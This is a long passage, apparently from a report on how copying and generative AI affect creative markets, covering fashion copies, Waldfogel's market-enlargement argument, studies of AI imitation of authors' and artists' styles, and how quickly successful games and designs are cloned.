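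Overexposure is the effect of induced obsolescence on the old design, so these numbers are less damaging to the piracy paradox than they look. Raustiala and Sprigman expect customers who abandon an overexposed handbag to buy a new one, and the model doesn't count that sale. The average apparel loss is well below the 29 percent that a maker could afford to lose in the earlier calculation, and the average handbag loss is above it. If the next design has only an even chance of success, even the apparel loss is too large.

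On average, the simulated copies helped the original for about a year, while it was still becoming known, and did more harm than good after that. A legal ban on copies that lasted less than a year therefore achieved little and slightly reduced the value of some apparel. Even with a three-year ban, most of the harm remained. Copies also helped more when a design would have spread slowly by itself, which suggests that an obscure designer has more to gain from being copied than a famous one, as long as people can find out who the designer is.

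Appel and colleagues built that last condition into their model. They never observed the same product with and without a copy. They assumed that a copy in the street creates as much interest in the design as an original does, and that people who become interested can buy the original. The size of the acceleration effect depends on those assumptions. The results also depend on an industry estimate that copies make up 5 percent of American fashion sales.

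### How close the copy is

Zijun Shi, Xiao Liu, Dokyun Lee and Kannan Srinivasan tested directly whether resemblance matters in a *Journal of Marketing Research* study. Ryu and Ertekin summarise it in *How Fast-Fashion Copycats Hurt—and Help—High-End Fashion Brands*. The study used 64,681 posts from 2013 to 2017 by 10,262 people on a social network for sharing outfit photographs. Image-recognition software measured how distinctive each item was and how well the items in an outfit went together. From this, the researchers estimated what users valued in a brand and a style.

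One study of fashion found that cheap copycats took some users away from premium brands but also brought others in. One reason is that people mix cheap and expensive items in one outfit, so an affordable jacket can make a designer bag more useful. Another reason is that users who became popular by posting stylish outfits got more out of wearing premium brands, and could attract sponsors who reduced the cost.

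Shi and colleagues then added 1,380 pairs of originals and copies, and used their estimates to simulate hypothetical laws. In the simulations, premium brands gained from a ban on only extremely similar copies, but lost when the ban also covered moderately similar ones, because it removed products that had been attracting customers. A summary from HKUST, Shi's university, quotes the researchers as saying that a copyright policy limited to "extremely similar designs" might benefit premium brands.

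This fits Hemphill and Suk's distinction fairly well. It also adds to the results from Appel and colleagues, who reason that closer copies create more interest in the original. Closer copies also substitute more for the original, and in the simulations by Shi and colleagues this effect outweighs the benefit when the copy is nearly identical. Their study measures what people chose to post, not what they bought. All the originals came from premium brands, whose names many users already knew, so the study provides little evidence about the midrange designers Hemphill and Suk worry about.

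### Whether buyers can find the source

A copy that resembles an original helps the original's maker only if it also leads some buyers back to them. A few studies suggest what happens when a copy can do this.

Counterfeits are an extreme case of copying because they carry the brand's name. Appel and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Yi Qian of shoe sales in China before and after 1995, when counterfeiting there rose sharply. The counterfeiting raised sales of high-end authentic shoes and lowered sales of low-end ones. The fakes advertised the brand, but only the expensive shoes gained enough from this to outweigh the lost customers. Qian and two colleagues also studied how brands respond and concluded that counterfeits can stimulate innovation, according to *Counterfeiting improves fashion quality, study finds* (2015).

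Ross, Kwon and Woo (2018), in *The Effects of Design Piracy on Consumer Perception*, showed 260 college students the work of two small independent designers and examined how their opinions changed when they learned that a large company had copied it. The students then rated both designers as more creative and one of the designs as more unusual, but their attitude to the brands did not improve. Nobody in the experiment bought anything, so the designers' better reputation may not raise their income. The students also admired the designers more because they were told about the copying, and most people who buy a copied dress never hear about it.

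Buyers often learn even less about the original from an AI imitation, since it usually carries no name. At the 20 percent substitution rate that Appel and colleagues assume for apparel, every 100 copies sold displace about 20 sales of the original, so the copies must bring in 20 new customers to make up the loss. Copies without a name will bring in very few. If acceleration disappeared from the study's results and nothing else changed, the average loss would rise from about 9 percent to about 15 for apparel, and from about 37 percent to about 56 for handbags. These figures are rough, since a design that spread more slowly would also be less overexposed.

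AI imitation may also harm an illustrator when no single picture looks like a copy. Hemphill and Suk would probably class a new scene in the illustrator's style as an interpretation, which they think does little harm. That reasoning suits a dress designer, who sells particular dresses, but an illustrator who lives on commissions sells the style itself. A client who wants a cover in that style may be equally happy with an imitation whose content is entirely new. The harm depends on how well the imitation serves the buyer's purpose.

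Some imitations will still help the artists they copy. People can recognise a famous artist's style without a label, much as they can the Chanel jacket. A notice naming a less well-known artist might bring them clients, as Geddes suggested about Kim Jung Gi. Users who type an artist's name into an image generator already know the artist, so the discovery effect depends on the people who see the finished picture, which doesn't come with the prompt.

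Induced obsolescence has the same problem. It also works only for products that people value less as they become common, which is true of handbags and perhaps of advertising images, but not of most songs and novels. Where it applies, many AI imitations could quickly tire buyers of a style and make them want a new one. The illustrator who invented the old style profits only if those buyers know to go to that illustrator for the next one.

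## The case that cheaper production enlarges the market

Cheap production would change creative markets even if nobody copied anyone. In *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age*, the economist Joel Waldfogel (2017) argued that when works cost less to make and release, people release many more of them, some turn out far better than expected, and buyers gain even if the average work gets worse. He was writing about digital recording, distribution and sale, several years before generative models reached the public. He and Imke Reimers have since applied the argument to AI-written books.

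### Why unpredictability makes extra works valuable

Waldfogel imagines a gatekeeper, such as a record label, that estimates what each project will earn and approves those it expects to earn more than they cost. If its estimates were always right, lower costs would add only works less popular than any already on sale. Buyers would gain a little, as they do when a shop makes room for obscure titles.

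Gatekeepers turn away some projects that would have been hits because, as Caves put it, "nobody knows" in advance which ones will succeed. When costs fall, those projects get made too, although most of the additional projects still fail.

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, used a model of American song sales in 2011 to estimate what buyers would lose if two thirds of that year's new songs had never come out. They chose two thirds because the number of new songs had tripled between 2000 and 2008. Buyers would lose about $0.5 million if the missing songs were the worst sellers, but about $10 million if they were the songs that looked least promising before release, judging by facts such as the artist's earlier sales and record label.

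That ratio depends on how badly the industry predicts hits. The forecasts in the model explained about a third of the variation in songs' success. When Aguiar and Waldfogel raised that share to 43 percent, the ratio fell from 20 to below 8. Counting the extra songs from every year since 2000, they also put the gain at only $43 million in a year when Americans spent $7 billion on recorded music.

### Music and self-published books before AI

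The music industry lost more than half its American revenue after the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, but costs fell even faster. An industry body put the cost of launching a new artist's album at $1 million, while an artist with a computer could put a song on iTunes for about $10. Although lower revenue alone should have led musicians to release less, the number of new songs a year rose from about 50,000 in 1988 to almost 350,000 in 2007, by one database's count.

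Many of these songs were presumably bad, but Waldfogel found that, after adjusting for the music's age, listeners played and bought music released after 1999 more than music from the 1990s. Independent labels, which mostly signed artists the major labels had passed over, raised their share of top-selling albums from about 12 percent to 35 percent between 2000 and 2010. The lottery argument predicts this, although some of those artists may have preferred an independent label once they no longer needed a major one.

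Books followed a similar path after Amazon launched the Kindle in 2007 and let authors publish without an agent or editor. Waldfogel and Reimers (2015), in *Storming the gatekeepers*, found that originally self-published books made up a tenth of bestseller listings by 2013, and almost a third in romantic fiction. They also estimated that lower prices, which they attributed to digitisation, added $2–3 billion a year to consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a product beyond the price they pay.

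Some authors gained as well. Peukert and Reimers (2018), in *Digital Disintermediation and Efficiency in the Market for Ideas*, studied more than 90,000 licence deals for books and found that authors got better terms from publishers once self-publishing gave them an alternative.

Waldfogel has doubts about how long such a boom lasts. In an interview with the American Economic Association, he suggested that part of the boom might come from a backlog of manuscripts that nobody would publish before, and part from streaming companies that were spending heavily to compete.

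### What changes when the machine does the writing

Digital recording and distribution didn't write anyone's songs. A language model can write the book, so it may change how good books are as well as how many appear. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore treat each new work's quality, δ, as a random draw from a bell curve with a mean and a spread (its standard deviation). Quality here means whatever makes people buy. If n works come out, buyers' surplus is proportional to

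ln(1 + Σe^δ)

where the sum runs over all n works. The 1 stands for the choice to buy nothing, which has a quality of zero. Because of the exponential, good works count for much more than poor ones: a work 3 points better than another contributes about 20 times as much. The logarithm makes each addition worth less as the market fills up.

A hypothetical market has 1,000 works with a mean quality of −7 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean is negative because most people would rather buy nothing than a work picked at random. The works' exponentiated qualities sum to about 1.5, so surplus is ln 2.5, or 0.92, and 60 percent of people buy something. Then 2,000 more works go on sale alongside the original 1,000. The table gives the quality of the hundredth-best work in points above the original mean.

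| The 2,000 new works | Hundredth-best work | Buyers' gain | Buyers' gain if works are closer substitutes | Sales of the original 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 | – | – | – |
| Same mean, same spread | 1.83 | +86% | +45% | −55% |
| Mean 1 point lower, same spread | 1.39 | +40% | +11% | −31% |
| Mean 1 point lower, spread of 0.2 | 1.28 | +26% | +2.5% | −21% |

The best works improve a lot when the new works are as good as the old ones on average. They improve slightly when the mean falls but the spread stays wide, because a few of the 2,000 new works are still near the top. If the mean falls and the spread is narrow, the new works are all mediocre and the best works are no better than before.

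It may seem odd that buyers gain 26 percent from works that are all mediocre. The formula assumes that every buyer has a separate, random liking for every work, so 2,000 more works give each buyer 2,000 more chances of finding one that happens to suit. That is generous if the new works are much alike. For their own estimates, Reimers and Waldfogel use a version in which works replace one another more easily than they replace buying nothing:

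ln(1 + (Σe^(δ/(1−r)))^(1−r))

When r is 0, the model reduces to the simple formula. As r approaches 1, buyers see little difference between works except in quality. The fourth column uses their value of r, 0.443, and adjusts the mean so that 60 percent of buyers still buy something at the start. The gain from mediocre works then almost disappears.

In Reimers and Waldfogel's own illustration, the whole market changes, including the old works. They compare 200,000 works with a mean quality of 0 to a million with a mean of −0.5 and the same spread, and present the 200th-best work as better in the larger market. With those numbers, that work should be slightly worse, at about 3.04 against 3.09. Works at roughly the top 700 ranks are slightly worse in the larger market, and those at lower ranks are better. So five times as many attempts may not produce better hits if the average attempt is worse,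 though they can still improve the middle of the market.

### Buyers can gain while creators lose

The last column of the table shows the main objection. When 2,000 equally good works arrive, the share of buyers who buy something rises from 60 to 82 percent, so the market does grow. But only 27 percent of all buyers now choose one of the original 1,000 works, and sales of those works fall by more than half. This is market dilution, and it occurs in the same case where buyers gain the most. The number of buyers would have to more than double for the original creators to sell as much as before.

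Waldfogel's argument is mostly about buyers, so it is compatible with the fear that creators will earn less. It applies to creators' incomes only if demand grows about as fast as supply.

Digitisation offers a rough test of whether cheaper production enlarges the market. *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* (Waldfogel, 2022) uses American tax records to count self-employed people in the arts, publishing, film and music. Their number doubled between 1997 and 2016, from about half a million to a million. Their total earnings rose by only half, from about $16 billion to $24 billion, so demand grew, but more slowly than the number of workers. Average earnings fell from $30,000 to about $24,000 after inflation.

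That fall could mean that everyone earned less, or that many part-timers joined and pulled the average down. Waldfogel leans towards the second explanation because household surveys show stable earnings at the top and middle of creative occupations and a decline at the bottom. But the surveys don't follow the same people over time, so they can't show what happened to a particular established writer or musician. They also don't separate people who made something new from people who followed a trend.

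### Works that nobody finds

The formula also assumes that buyers can consider every work without spending any time or effort. *From Publishers to Self-Publishing* (2016) argues that after digitisation the problem in publishing may now be that buyers can't tell which books are good, rather than that there are too few.

Suppose each buyer in the invented market looks at only 100 works, picked at random. Adding the 2,000 works with the lower mean and the same spread then lowers that buyer's surplus by 40 percent instead of raising it by 40 percent. The buyer sees as many works as before, and most of them are now worse.

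Real shops don't show products at random, but their screen space is limited, so new products compete for the few visible places (Ershov 2022). Ershov (2024), in *Variety-Based Congestion in Online Markets*, tested the effect using Google's redesign of part of its Android app store. The redesign drew in more apps, and each app got fewer downloads and less use as the number grew. Congestion cancelled about 40 percent of what users would otherwise have gained from the extra variety. Most of the apps were free, so the result may not carry over exactly to books or songs, but browsing takes time in those markets too.

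Waldfogel replies that digital markets also make new work easier to find. A radio station that plays a song ten times to 100,000 people uses a million listens to learn whether they like it, while a streaming service can try the song on a few people whose tastes suggest they might. The rise of independent labels and self-published bestsellers suggests that buyers coped with the earlier surge in new work. But AI-written books are far cheaper to produce, and if they make buyers as wary as the Authors Guild says, good books by new authors may still go unnoticed.

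### Creators who do not use AI

In Reimers and Waldfogel's theory, people create a work when they expect to get more out of it than it costs them. Established creators who don't use AI have the same costs as before and make works of the same quality, so whether they keep creating depends on how many sales they lose to newcomers.

In the earlier example, a style that cost $20,000 and had a year's lead time earned its originator $36,000, for a net gain of $16,000. If sales fall by 31 percent, as in the table's second case, the originator nets about $5,000. If they fall by 55 percent, the originator loses about $3,600 and would do better not to start. Creators who use AI to halve the cost of each attempt can withstand a larger fall. After a 31 percent fall in sales, they break even if two styles in five succeed, compared with five in nine before AI.

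If the new works are mostly poor, the theory predicts that creators who avoid AI will carry on much as before. That fits one finding in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), that previously active authors have kept producing books without AI text at a stable rate. Steady output doesn't prove steady income, because many authors would keep writing for less money.

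As the models improve, the market moves up the table, from many mediocre works towards many works as good as the old ones. The predicted gains to buyers and losses to the original creators both grow at each step.

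## How closely a model can imitate a style, and at what cost

People who fear that copies will take an original creator's sales assume that the copies are good and that almost anyone can make them. Both depend on the method. The simplest is to type the creator's name into a prompt. An imitator can also put examples of the work into the prompt, fine-tune a model on the creator's works, or download a small add-on file that somebody else has already trained. These methods differ in price, in the skill they take, and in how many existing works they require, which affects the creator's lead time over imitators.

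### Typing the artist's name

Asking an image generator for an artist's style by name takes no skill and no copies of the artist's work, and costs only what the generator charges. In *Generative AI and Artists*, Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.5 million prompts from early users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, and found an artist's name in 45.7 percent of them. Fifty artists accounted for just over half of the prompts that named an artist, led by the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski.

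Putting an artist's name in a prompt only works if the model learned what the artist's work looks like during training. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many pictures that takes. They compared artists within existing models, because they thought the direct test, training a series of models on different numbers of pictures by the same artist, would cost about $10 million. For two sets of 400 artists, they estimated how many pictures by each artist were in the training data, generated 1,000 images in that artist's style, and used a neural network to score how closely the images resembled the real works.

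Imitation scores jumped once the training data contained enough pictures by an artist, between 208 and 416 depending on the model and on whether the artists were classical or modern. Verma and colleagues give a wider range of 200 to 700 because they also studied faces, which usually needed more pictures. When they trained models on new subjects as a check, the thresholds were within about 10 percent of their estimates.

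Training data can contain the same work many times. Van Gogh made roughly 2,000 paintings and drawings, but one model's data contained about 213,000 pictures of his work. An artist whose few successful images appear on thousands of websites may reach the threshold for imitation sooner than a prolific artist whose work is rarely shared. An illustrator with fewer than 200 pictures online was probably safe from imitation by name, and so was anyone whose style appeared after the developer had collected the data. But the threshold is an average across artists, so it doesn't show whether a model can imitate a particular artist. The models date from 2022, and newer ones may need fewer pictures.

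Early image models often failed to imitate even prolific artists. Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, trained software to recognise the work of 372 artists who each had at least 100 works on WikiArt. The software identified 89 percent of the artists from genuine works it had not seen before. The researchers then asked three early image models for pictures by each artist, using the titles of real works. The software attributed at least half the results to the right artist in only about 20 percent of cases. The closest copies were mostly of famous painters such as Van Gogh and Monet, but they included two living artists, Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka. The researchers expected copying to become more common as models improved, so the 20 percent figure is best read as applying to early models.

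Both experiments used software to measure resemblance, and *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (2026) warns that a common scoring method can mislead. Verma and colleagues did compare their scores with human judgements and found that the two agreed well.

### Putting examples in the prompt

An imitator can avoid the threshold by supplying examples of the creator's work. Many chatbots now accept long prompts and uploaded pictures, so a few samples and a clear description may be enough, even if the model's training data included nothing by the creator.

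Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how closely models can imitate an author's prose. They chose 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Five doctoral students in English literature helped them write a prompt for each author. Each prompt contained 20 excerpts from the author's books and described the author's style and the content of the new passage.

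Three chatbots from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words from these prompts. So did 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, who earned $75 a passage, could choose which authors to imitate and had no time limit. The same writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages. When judging style, both groups also saw the original passage by the author being imitated.

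The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage, with the odds ratio in brackets. It includes the fine-tuned models described below.

| AI passages | Judges | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples | Trained writers | 29% (0.16) | 27% (0.13) |
| Prompted with examples | General readers | 51% (1.06) | 57% (1.82) |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Trained writers | 74% (8.16) | 58% (1.87) |
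| Fine-tuned on the author | General readers | 80% (16.65) | 70% (5.42) |

The odds ratios are easy to misread. They divide the odds that readers chose the AI passage by the odds that they chose the human one. If p is the share of comparisons that the AI passage won, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

Because the odds ratio is the square of the odds that the AI passage won, a ratio of 8.16 means that it won about 74 percent of the time, nearly three times as often as the human one. The Decoder's *AI models can mimic famous authors’ writing styles using just two books* reported instead that experts chose it eight times more often. The table's percentages for prompted passages come from applying the same formula to the published odds ratios.

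When the chatbots were given only examples, trained writers clearly preferred the work of other trained writers. General readers were almost evenly split on style and slightly preferred the AI prose. Publishers sell mostly to general readers, so an imitation that an expert would reject may still find buyers. However, general readers barely agreed with one another, so the near-even split on style reflects differing tastes more than a shared view that the passages were equally good.

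General readers didn't always want a close imitation either. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* quotes one who complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, whose sentences are famously long.

### Fine-tuning on one author's books

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each of 30 living authors. They bought the authors' complete works as ebooks, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o write a plain description of what happens in each excerpt. They trained each model to produce the author's actual words from these descriptions. After thousands of such pairs, a model can take a description of a new scene and write it in the author's manner. The team kept the passages that the writers had imitated out of the training data, and found little word-for-word overlap between the new passages and the originals.

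Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' verdict and strengthened the general readers' preference, as the lower half of the table shows. The AI passages won most comparisons on style for 29 of the 30 authors, and on quality for 28. This seems to be partly because fine-tuning removed clichés and other habits that give chatbots away. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages, 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones.

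Fine-tuning takes some technical skill, to prepare the data and use the developer's training service, but no literary skill. Training cost $25 per million tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes), and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost another $3. The total ranged from $25 to $276 per author, with a median of $81. The trained writers would have charged about $25,000 for 100,000 words.

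The $81 covers only raw text. It leaves out the ebooks and, more importantly, the work of turning short passages into a coherent novel. If that work took an editor 200 hours at $40 an hour, the imitation would cost about $8,100, nearly all of it for human work. That is roughly a third of the professional fee.

Imitators' starting costs were already low in the earlier example, so the bigger change is that more people can imitate, and each of them can imitate more authors. A human writer has to study each author's style separately, while one small research team used the same procedure to produce 30 imitators.

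A model can also imitate an author who has published little. Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no relationship between the amount of training text and how often readers preferred the result. According to The Decoder, the model imitated Tony Tulathimutte, who had published two books, as well as it imitated Haruki Murakami.

### What a 450-word test leaves out

The human passages in this experiment were imitations too. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* explains that the researchers couldn't use the original authors' passages for comparison because judges might have already read them or found them online. The results show that a fine-tuned model can imitate Atwood better than a talented young writer can, but they leave open whether readers would prefer the imitation to Atwood.

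The fine-tuning result also rests on a single AI passage per author, each compared with three human ones. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (January 2026) adds limited independent support because it uses the same passages, with a smaller panel of 131 general readers. It also settles each pair by majority vote, which tends to widen a lead. Trained writers preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of pairs after prompting, and the AI passage in 62 percent after fine-tuning. Better independent support comes from a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones when neither was labeled. However, the quiz tested AI prose in general, and the margin was small.

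Passages of 200 to 450 words can show voice and sentence construction, but they show little of plot, character development or structure, which are much of what a novel's readers pay for. The models of 2024 could not keep a long story coherent without human help, though Chakrabarty and colleagues thought models eventually would. By March 2026 the publisher Hachette had withdrawn a horror novel over concerns that AI had helped to write it.

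The judges also didn't know whether they were reading AI or human writing. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes research in which listeners enjoyed and even preferred AI-generated songs, but changed their preferences when they learned that AI had made them. Blind tests therefore probably overstate how many buyers would switch to AI works if sellers labelled them. They may be a fair guide where sellers don't label them, and Chakrabarty and colleagues add that a much lower price could win over buyers who know a work is AI-generated.

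### Add-on models that anyone can share

Fine-tuning a whole model produces something too large to pass around easily. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. A generative model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves those grids alone and trains a small correction to add to them:

W′ = W + B × A

Here W is one of the original grids, and B and A are two narrow grids whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, it contains about 1.6 million numbers. If B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, together they contain about 164,000 numbers, a tenth as many. If they have 4 instead of 64, the share falls below 1 percent. The result is a small file, called an adapter, that works with the model its maker started from.

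Training an adapter for one artist takes far fewer pictures than the hundreds that Verma and colleagues found necessary for imitation by name. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* trained adapters for eight artists on 52 to 120 pictures each. *FREE-Switch* (2026) gives typical settings of 1,000 training steps with one picture at a time, so a model trained on 100 pictures processes each one about ten times. One good graphics card can easily handle this training. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes an adapter for the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* and a method that extracts a style from a single image. If the single-image method works well for an illustrator's style, others could imitate it as soon as the illustrator's first successful picture appears.

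Most imitators don't have to train anything, because they can download an adapter that someone else has published. The cost of starting is therefore close to zero for everyone but the first person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 221,304 adapters on CivitAI, a website for sharing image models, by January 2025. It also reports that programs with menus and buttons let people customise models without advanced technical skill. The count includes adapters for cartoon characters and real people's faces, so it greatly overstates the number of imitated artists. According to *Adapters as Data* (2026), public collections held hundreds of thousands of adapters by late 2026, though users still found it hard to predict what an adapter would do before trying it.

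Some software subtly alters pictures before an artist posts them, so that models learn the style badly. It gives only limited protection because, as Moayeri and colleagues note, it tends to need a lot of computing, lowers image quality and does not protect works already online.

### What artists make of their own imitations

Imitations of visual art have faced stricter judges than imitations of prose. In *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) asked twelve contemporary artists from five European countries to lend three works each. They uploaded each work to ChatGPT and asked for two new pieces in the artist's spirit, technique and style. The artists, who knew the results came from AI, rated them on average 3.58 out of 10 for how well they recognised their own style and 4.83 for artistic value.

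Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with a newer image model from Google's Gemini family, using the same works and prompt. In *Back to Back with a Copy*, they report that recognition rose to 4.99 while artistic value fell to 4.26. One artist, Philip Patkowitsch, thought Gemini's versions presented his work better than he did, but only because they reused parts of his original image, which he regarded as a copyright problem.

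Dinu and colleagues measured the distance between originals and imitations with five image-recognition networks. On a scale where zero means identical, ChatGPT's imitations averaged 0.06 from the originals on colour and texture and 0.46 on composition and fine detail. Gemini's figures were almost the same. Dinu and colleagues conclude that models reproduce the surface of a style but not its structure.

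The distances are weaker evidence for this than they look. Each network has its own scale, so 0.06 on one can't be compared directly with 0.46 on another. The prompt also included the instruction to use a "different composition and concept", so a model that followed it would have scored badly on composition.

The artists' comments show more clearly what the imitations got wrong. Ion Grigorescu had deliberately left a painting visually incomplete, and ChatGPT filled it in. Tom Chamberlain, who builds up his drawings by marking, erasing and redrawing until the surface looks almost weightless, said the imitations made him want "more hand, more touch". Ciprian Mureșan had painted communist youth as rebels and villains to mock Romanian propaganda of the 1980s, and both models replaced them with ordinary patriotic drummers, which reversed the point of the work. Even colour, which the networks scored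 as a success, drew complaints. Oana Năstăsache said that some of Gemini's colours looked dirty and that she would never have put them together.

The models reproduced the artists' look fairly well, but not the ideas behind it. Most of the twelve artists belong to one gallery, and collectors of conceptual art pay largely for the idea, so this limitation probably protects these artists better than it protects an illustrator whose clients want only the look. The look was also enough for the many people who had ChatGPT redraw their photographs in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli in 2025.

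### What an artist's name adds to the price

Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the dollar value of imitating an artist's style. They started with 50,000 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but one prompt ended with "in the style of" and the name of a popular artist. Software trained on people's choices predicted that people would prefer the image from the prompt naming the artist only about 51 percent of the time.

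In one experiment, 200 people chose between T-shirts with different AI-generated pictures and prices. The average person valued a picture in the style of Alphonse Mucha, the Art Nouveau poster artist, at $7.52 more than one of the same subject in no particular style. Ansel Adams's style added $3.44. Frida Kahlo's lowered the value by $2.71, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. In a second experiment, 168 people chose wall art priced between $14.99 and $49.99. Naming an artist added $4.67 on average, about a seventh of the middle price, but the effect varied widely, from roughly −$10 to +$20.

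The purchases in these experiments were hypothetical, the pictures were made with early models, and the comparison was always with another AI picture. The experiments therefore measure what a style is worth to the person selling the imitation, not how many sales the artist loses.

The wall-art experiment also varied what buyers knew about the artist's payment. People valued a picture more if the artist received a royalty on each sale than if the artist received nothing. A flat fee for letting the AI learn the style had no clear effect. People also paid more for pictures made without any named artist's style, so some seem to have objected to the imitation itself.

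## How quickly a successful style is copied for sale

Before a copy can take customers, an imitator has to notice that a work is succeeding, gather examples of it, make the copy, and get it in front of buyers. The time this takes is the originator's lead time. Generative models mainly speed up making the copy. Digital platforms had shortened the other three steps well before 2022, and AI tools now shorten them a little more.

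| Step | What platforms had already changed | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a success | Charts and view counts reveal hits within hours | Software that searches for rising designs |
| Gathering examples | Photographs, videos and demos are online | A few examples, or one short clip, can be enough |
| Making the copy | Fairly little | Hours or days of work instead of weeks for code, text and pictures |
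| Reaching buyers | App stores and marketplaces accept almost anyone | Quick adverts and listings, and tools that find copies for shoppers |

AI most shortens the time a copy takes to reach buyers when programming, drawing or designing used to take up most of that time. Suppose copies of a phone game and a dress each take 30 days to reach buyers. If programming and drawing take 25 of the game's days, and a model does that work in one, the copy arrives after 6 days. If designing takes 3 of the dress's days, a model that designs instantly still leaves 27 days, mostly for cutting, sewing and shipping.

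People make much AI imitation for fun and never sell it. These copies affect the originator's income mainly when they satisfy people who would otherwise have paid, or when someone else starts selling them.

### Clothes

Barnett and colleagues described fashion imitators who usually had to wait for the next season, but Raustiala and Sprigman quote an observer who complained in 1916 that copies of expensive American designs appeared within 48 hours. The observer wrote that the only defence was to keep bringing out new designs. One complaint doesn't show how common such fast copying was.

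Fast fashion later made fast production routine, and Zara became known for taking designs from sketch to shop in a few weeks. Some critics of copying argued that the internet had cut the time needed to copy a design to days, so copies could go on sale months before the designer delivered the original. Raustiala and Sprigman replied that the camera and the fax machine had made copying fast decades earlier.

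The best-known next-day copy may have taken longer than a day to make. *Designer plagiarism* (Finamore, 2020) describes how Kim Kardashian wore a 1998 Thierry Mugler dress and, within 24 hours, the fast-fashion company Fashion Nova advertised an identical one for $50. The Instagram account Diet Prada then found that the company's photographs of its version dated from four days before Kardashian wore the dress. Finamore mentions a denial but still finds the timing suspicious. If the dates are right, someone at the company knew in advance that she would wear the dress, and the copy took at least five days and probably longer.

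AI tools now help copiers notice designs and sell copies. In *AI has amplified fashion's knock-off problem. Now what?* (Oostermeijer, 2026), the founder of the knitwear label Elexiay says that fast-fashion platforms use AI to spot rising designs and flood the market before an independent designer can build momentum. A lawsuit similarly accuses the retailer Shein of using data gathered from outside the company to tell its suppliers what to make. Neither the founder's complaint nor the lawsuit includes the number of days copying takes.

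Kari Fry, who founded the label SUBSURFACE, told Oostermeijer that one of her dresses went viral and sold out, and that copies sold out while she couldn't fill her own orders. One of the shops that stocked her work bought a cheaper copy. In 2025 she began to see brands advertise copies with her own photographs, after using AI to change the model's face. This saves the copyist a photo shoot, but not the work of making the dress.

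Shoppers can also paste a picture of a designer piece into Dupe Finder, which uses generative AI to search the web for knock-offs. This reverses the discovery effect, because interest in the original leads the buyer to a copy.

### Phone games before generative AI

*Threes*, a puzzle game in which players slide and combine numbered tiles, came out for the iPhone in February 2014 after 14 months of work. Its makers said a clone beat them to a different market within six days, according to Pocket Gamer's *Threes risks being 'lost in the underbrush of copycats'*. Complex's *Threes developers discuss clones 2048* (2014) reports that the imitation *1024* followed 21 days after the original, and the browser game *2048* about a week and a half after that.

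Gabriele Cirulli, the hobbyist who made *2048*, earned only donations from the game, according to Kotaku's *2048's Massive Popularity Triggers Cloning Controversy*. He published its code for anyone to adapt, and other people soon released commercial versions, one of which became the top free iPhone app. Pocket Gamer's *There are 15 new Threes 2048 clones released on the App Store* counted 27 obvious knock-offs on a single Saturday.

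*Threes* still did well, reaching number one in 60 countries. Co-creator Greg Wohlwend told PocketGamer.biz, in *Fighting the monsters*, that it was the most successful game he had worked on. But it cost $2.99, and Boing Boing (2015) reports that the free clones reached many more players. A year later the makers released a free version with adverts. Asher Vollmer, the other creator, blamed their decision to charge for the game, so some of the players lost to the clones would probably never have paid.

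In the earlier example, losing 21 days of lead time would cost the originator only about $700, so generative AI could do little further harm by shortening the lead time of a simple puzzle game already on sale.

*Unpacking*, a game about emptying boxes after moving house, came out on computers and consoles in November 2021. A phone copy by an unrelated company topped Apple's free chart on 24 January 2022, according to Axios' *Another copycat game dropped from iOS, Android stores* (2022). The original wasn't available on phones, so the copy didn't have to compete with it there. Witch Beam, the small studio behind *Unpacking*, complained on Twitter, and the copy disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores within hours.

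A shop can end a copy's sales faster than a court could, but the creator of the original has to attract attention first. Copies also don't always earn more than the originals. *Dream Heights*, the large company Zynga's copy of *Tiny Tower* by the small studio NimbleBit, stayed among the 100 top-grossing games for about three months, but Pocket Gamer's *The Charticle just how successful are clones on the App Store anyway* concludes that *Tiny Tower* earned more.

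### Copies that go on sale before the original

On 17 March 2026 the game developer Freya Holmér posted a 50-second clip of a prototype version of *Tetris* in which the whole board rotates. Zwiezen (2026) reports in *People Are Quickly Cloning Indie Games Using AI Tools* that someone made a clone with AI coding tools within a few days, and that others then appeared in app stores. Charlie Greenman made one of the clones in about a day with a few prompts. Holmér's imitators needed only the video, whereas the people who copied *Threes* had a finished game to study.

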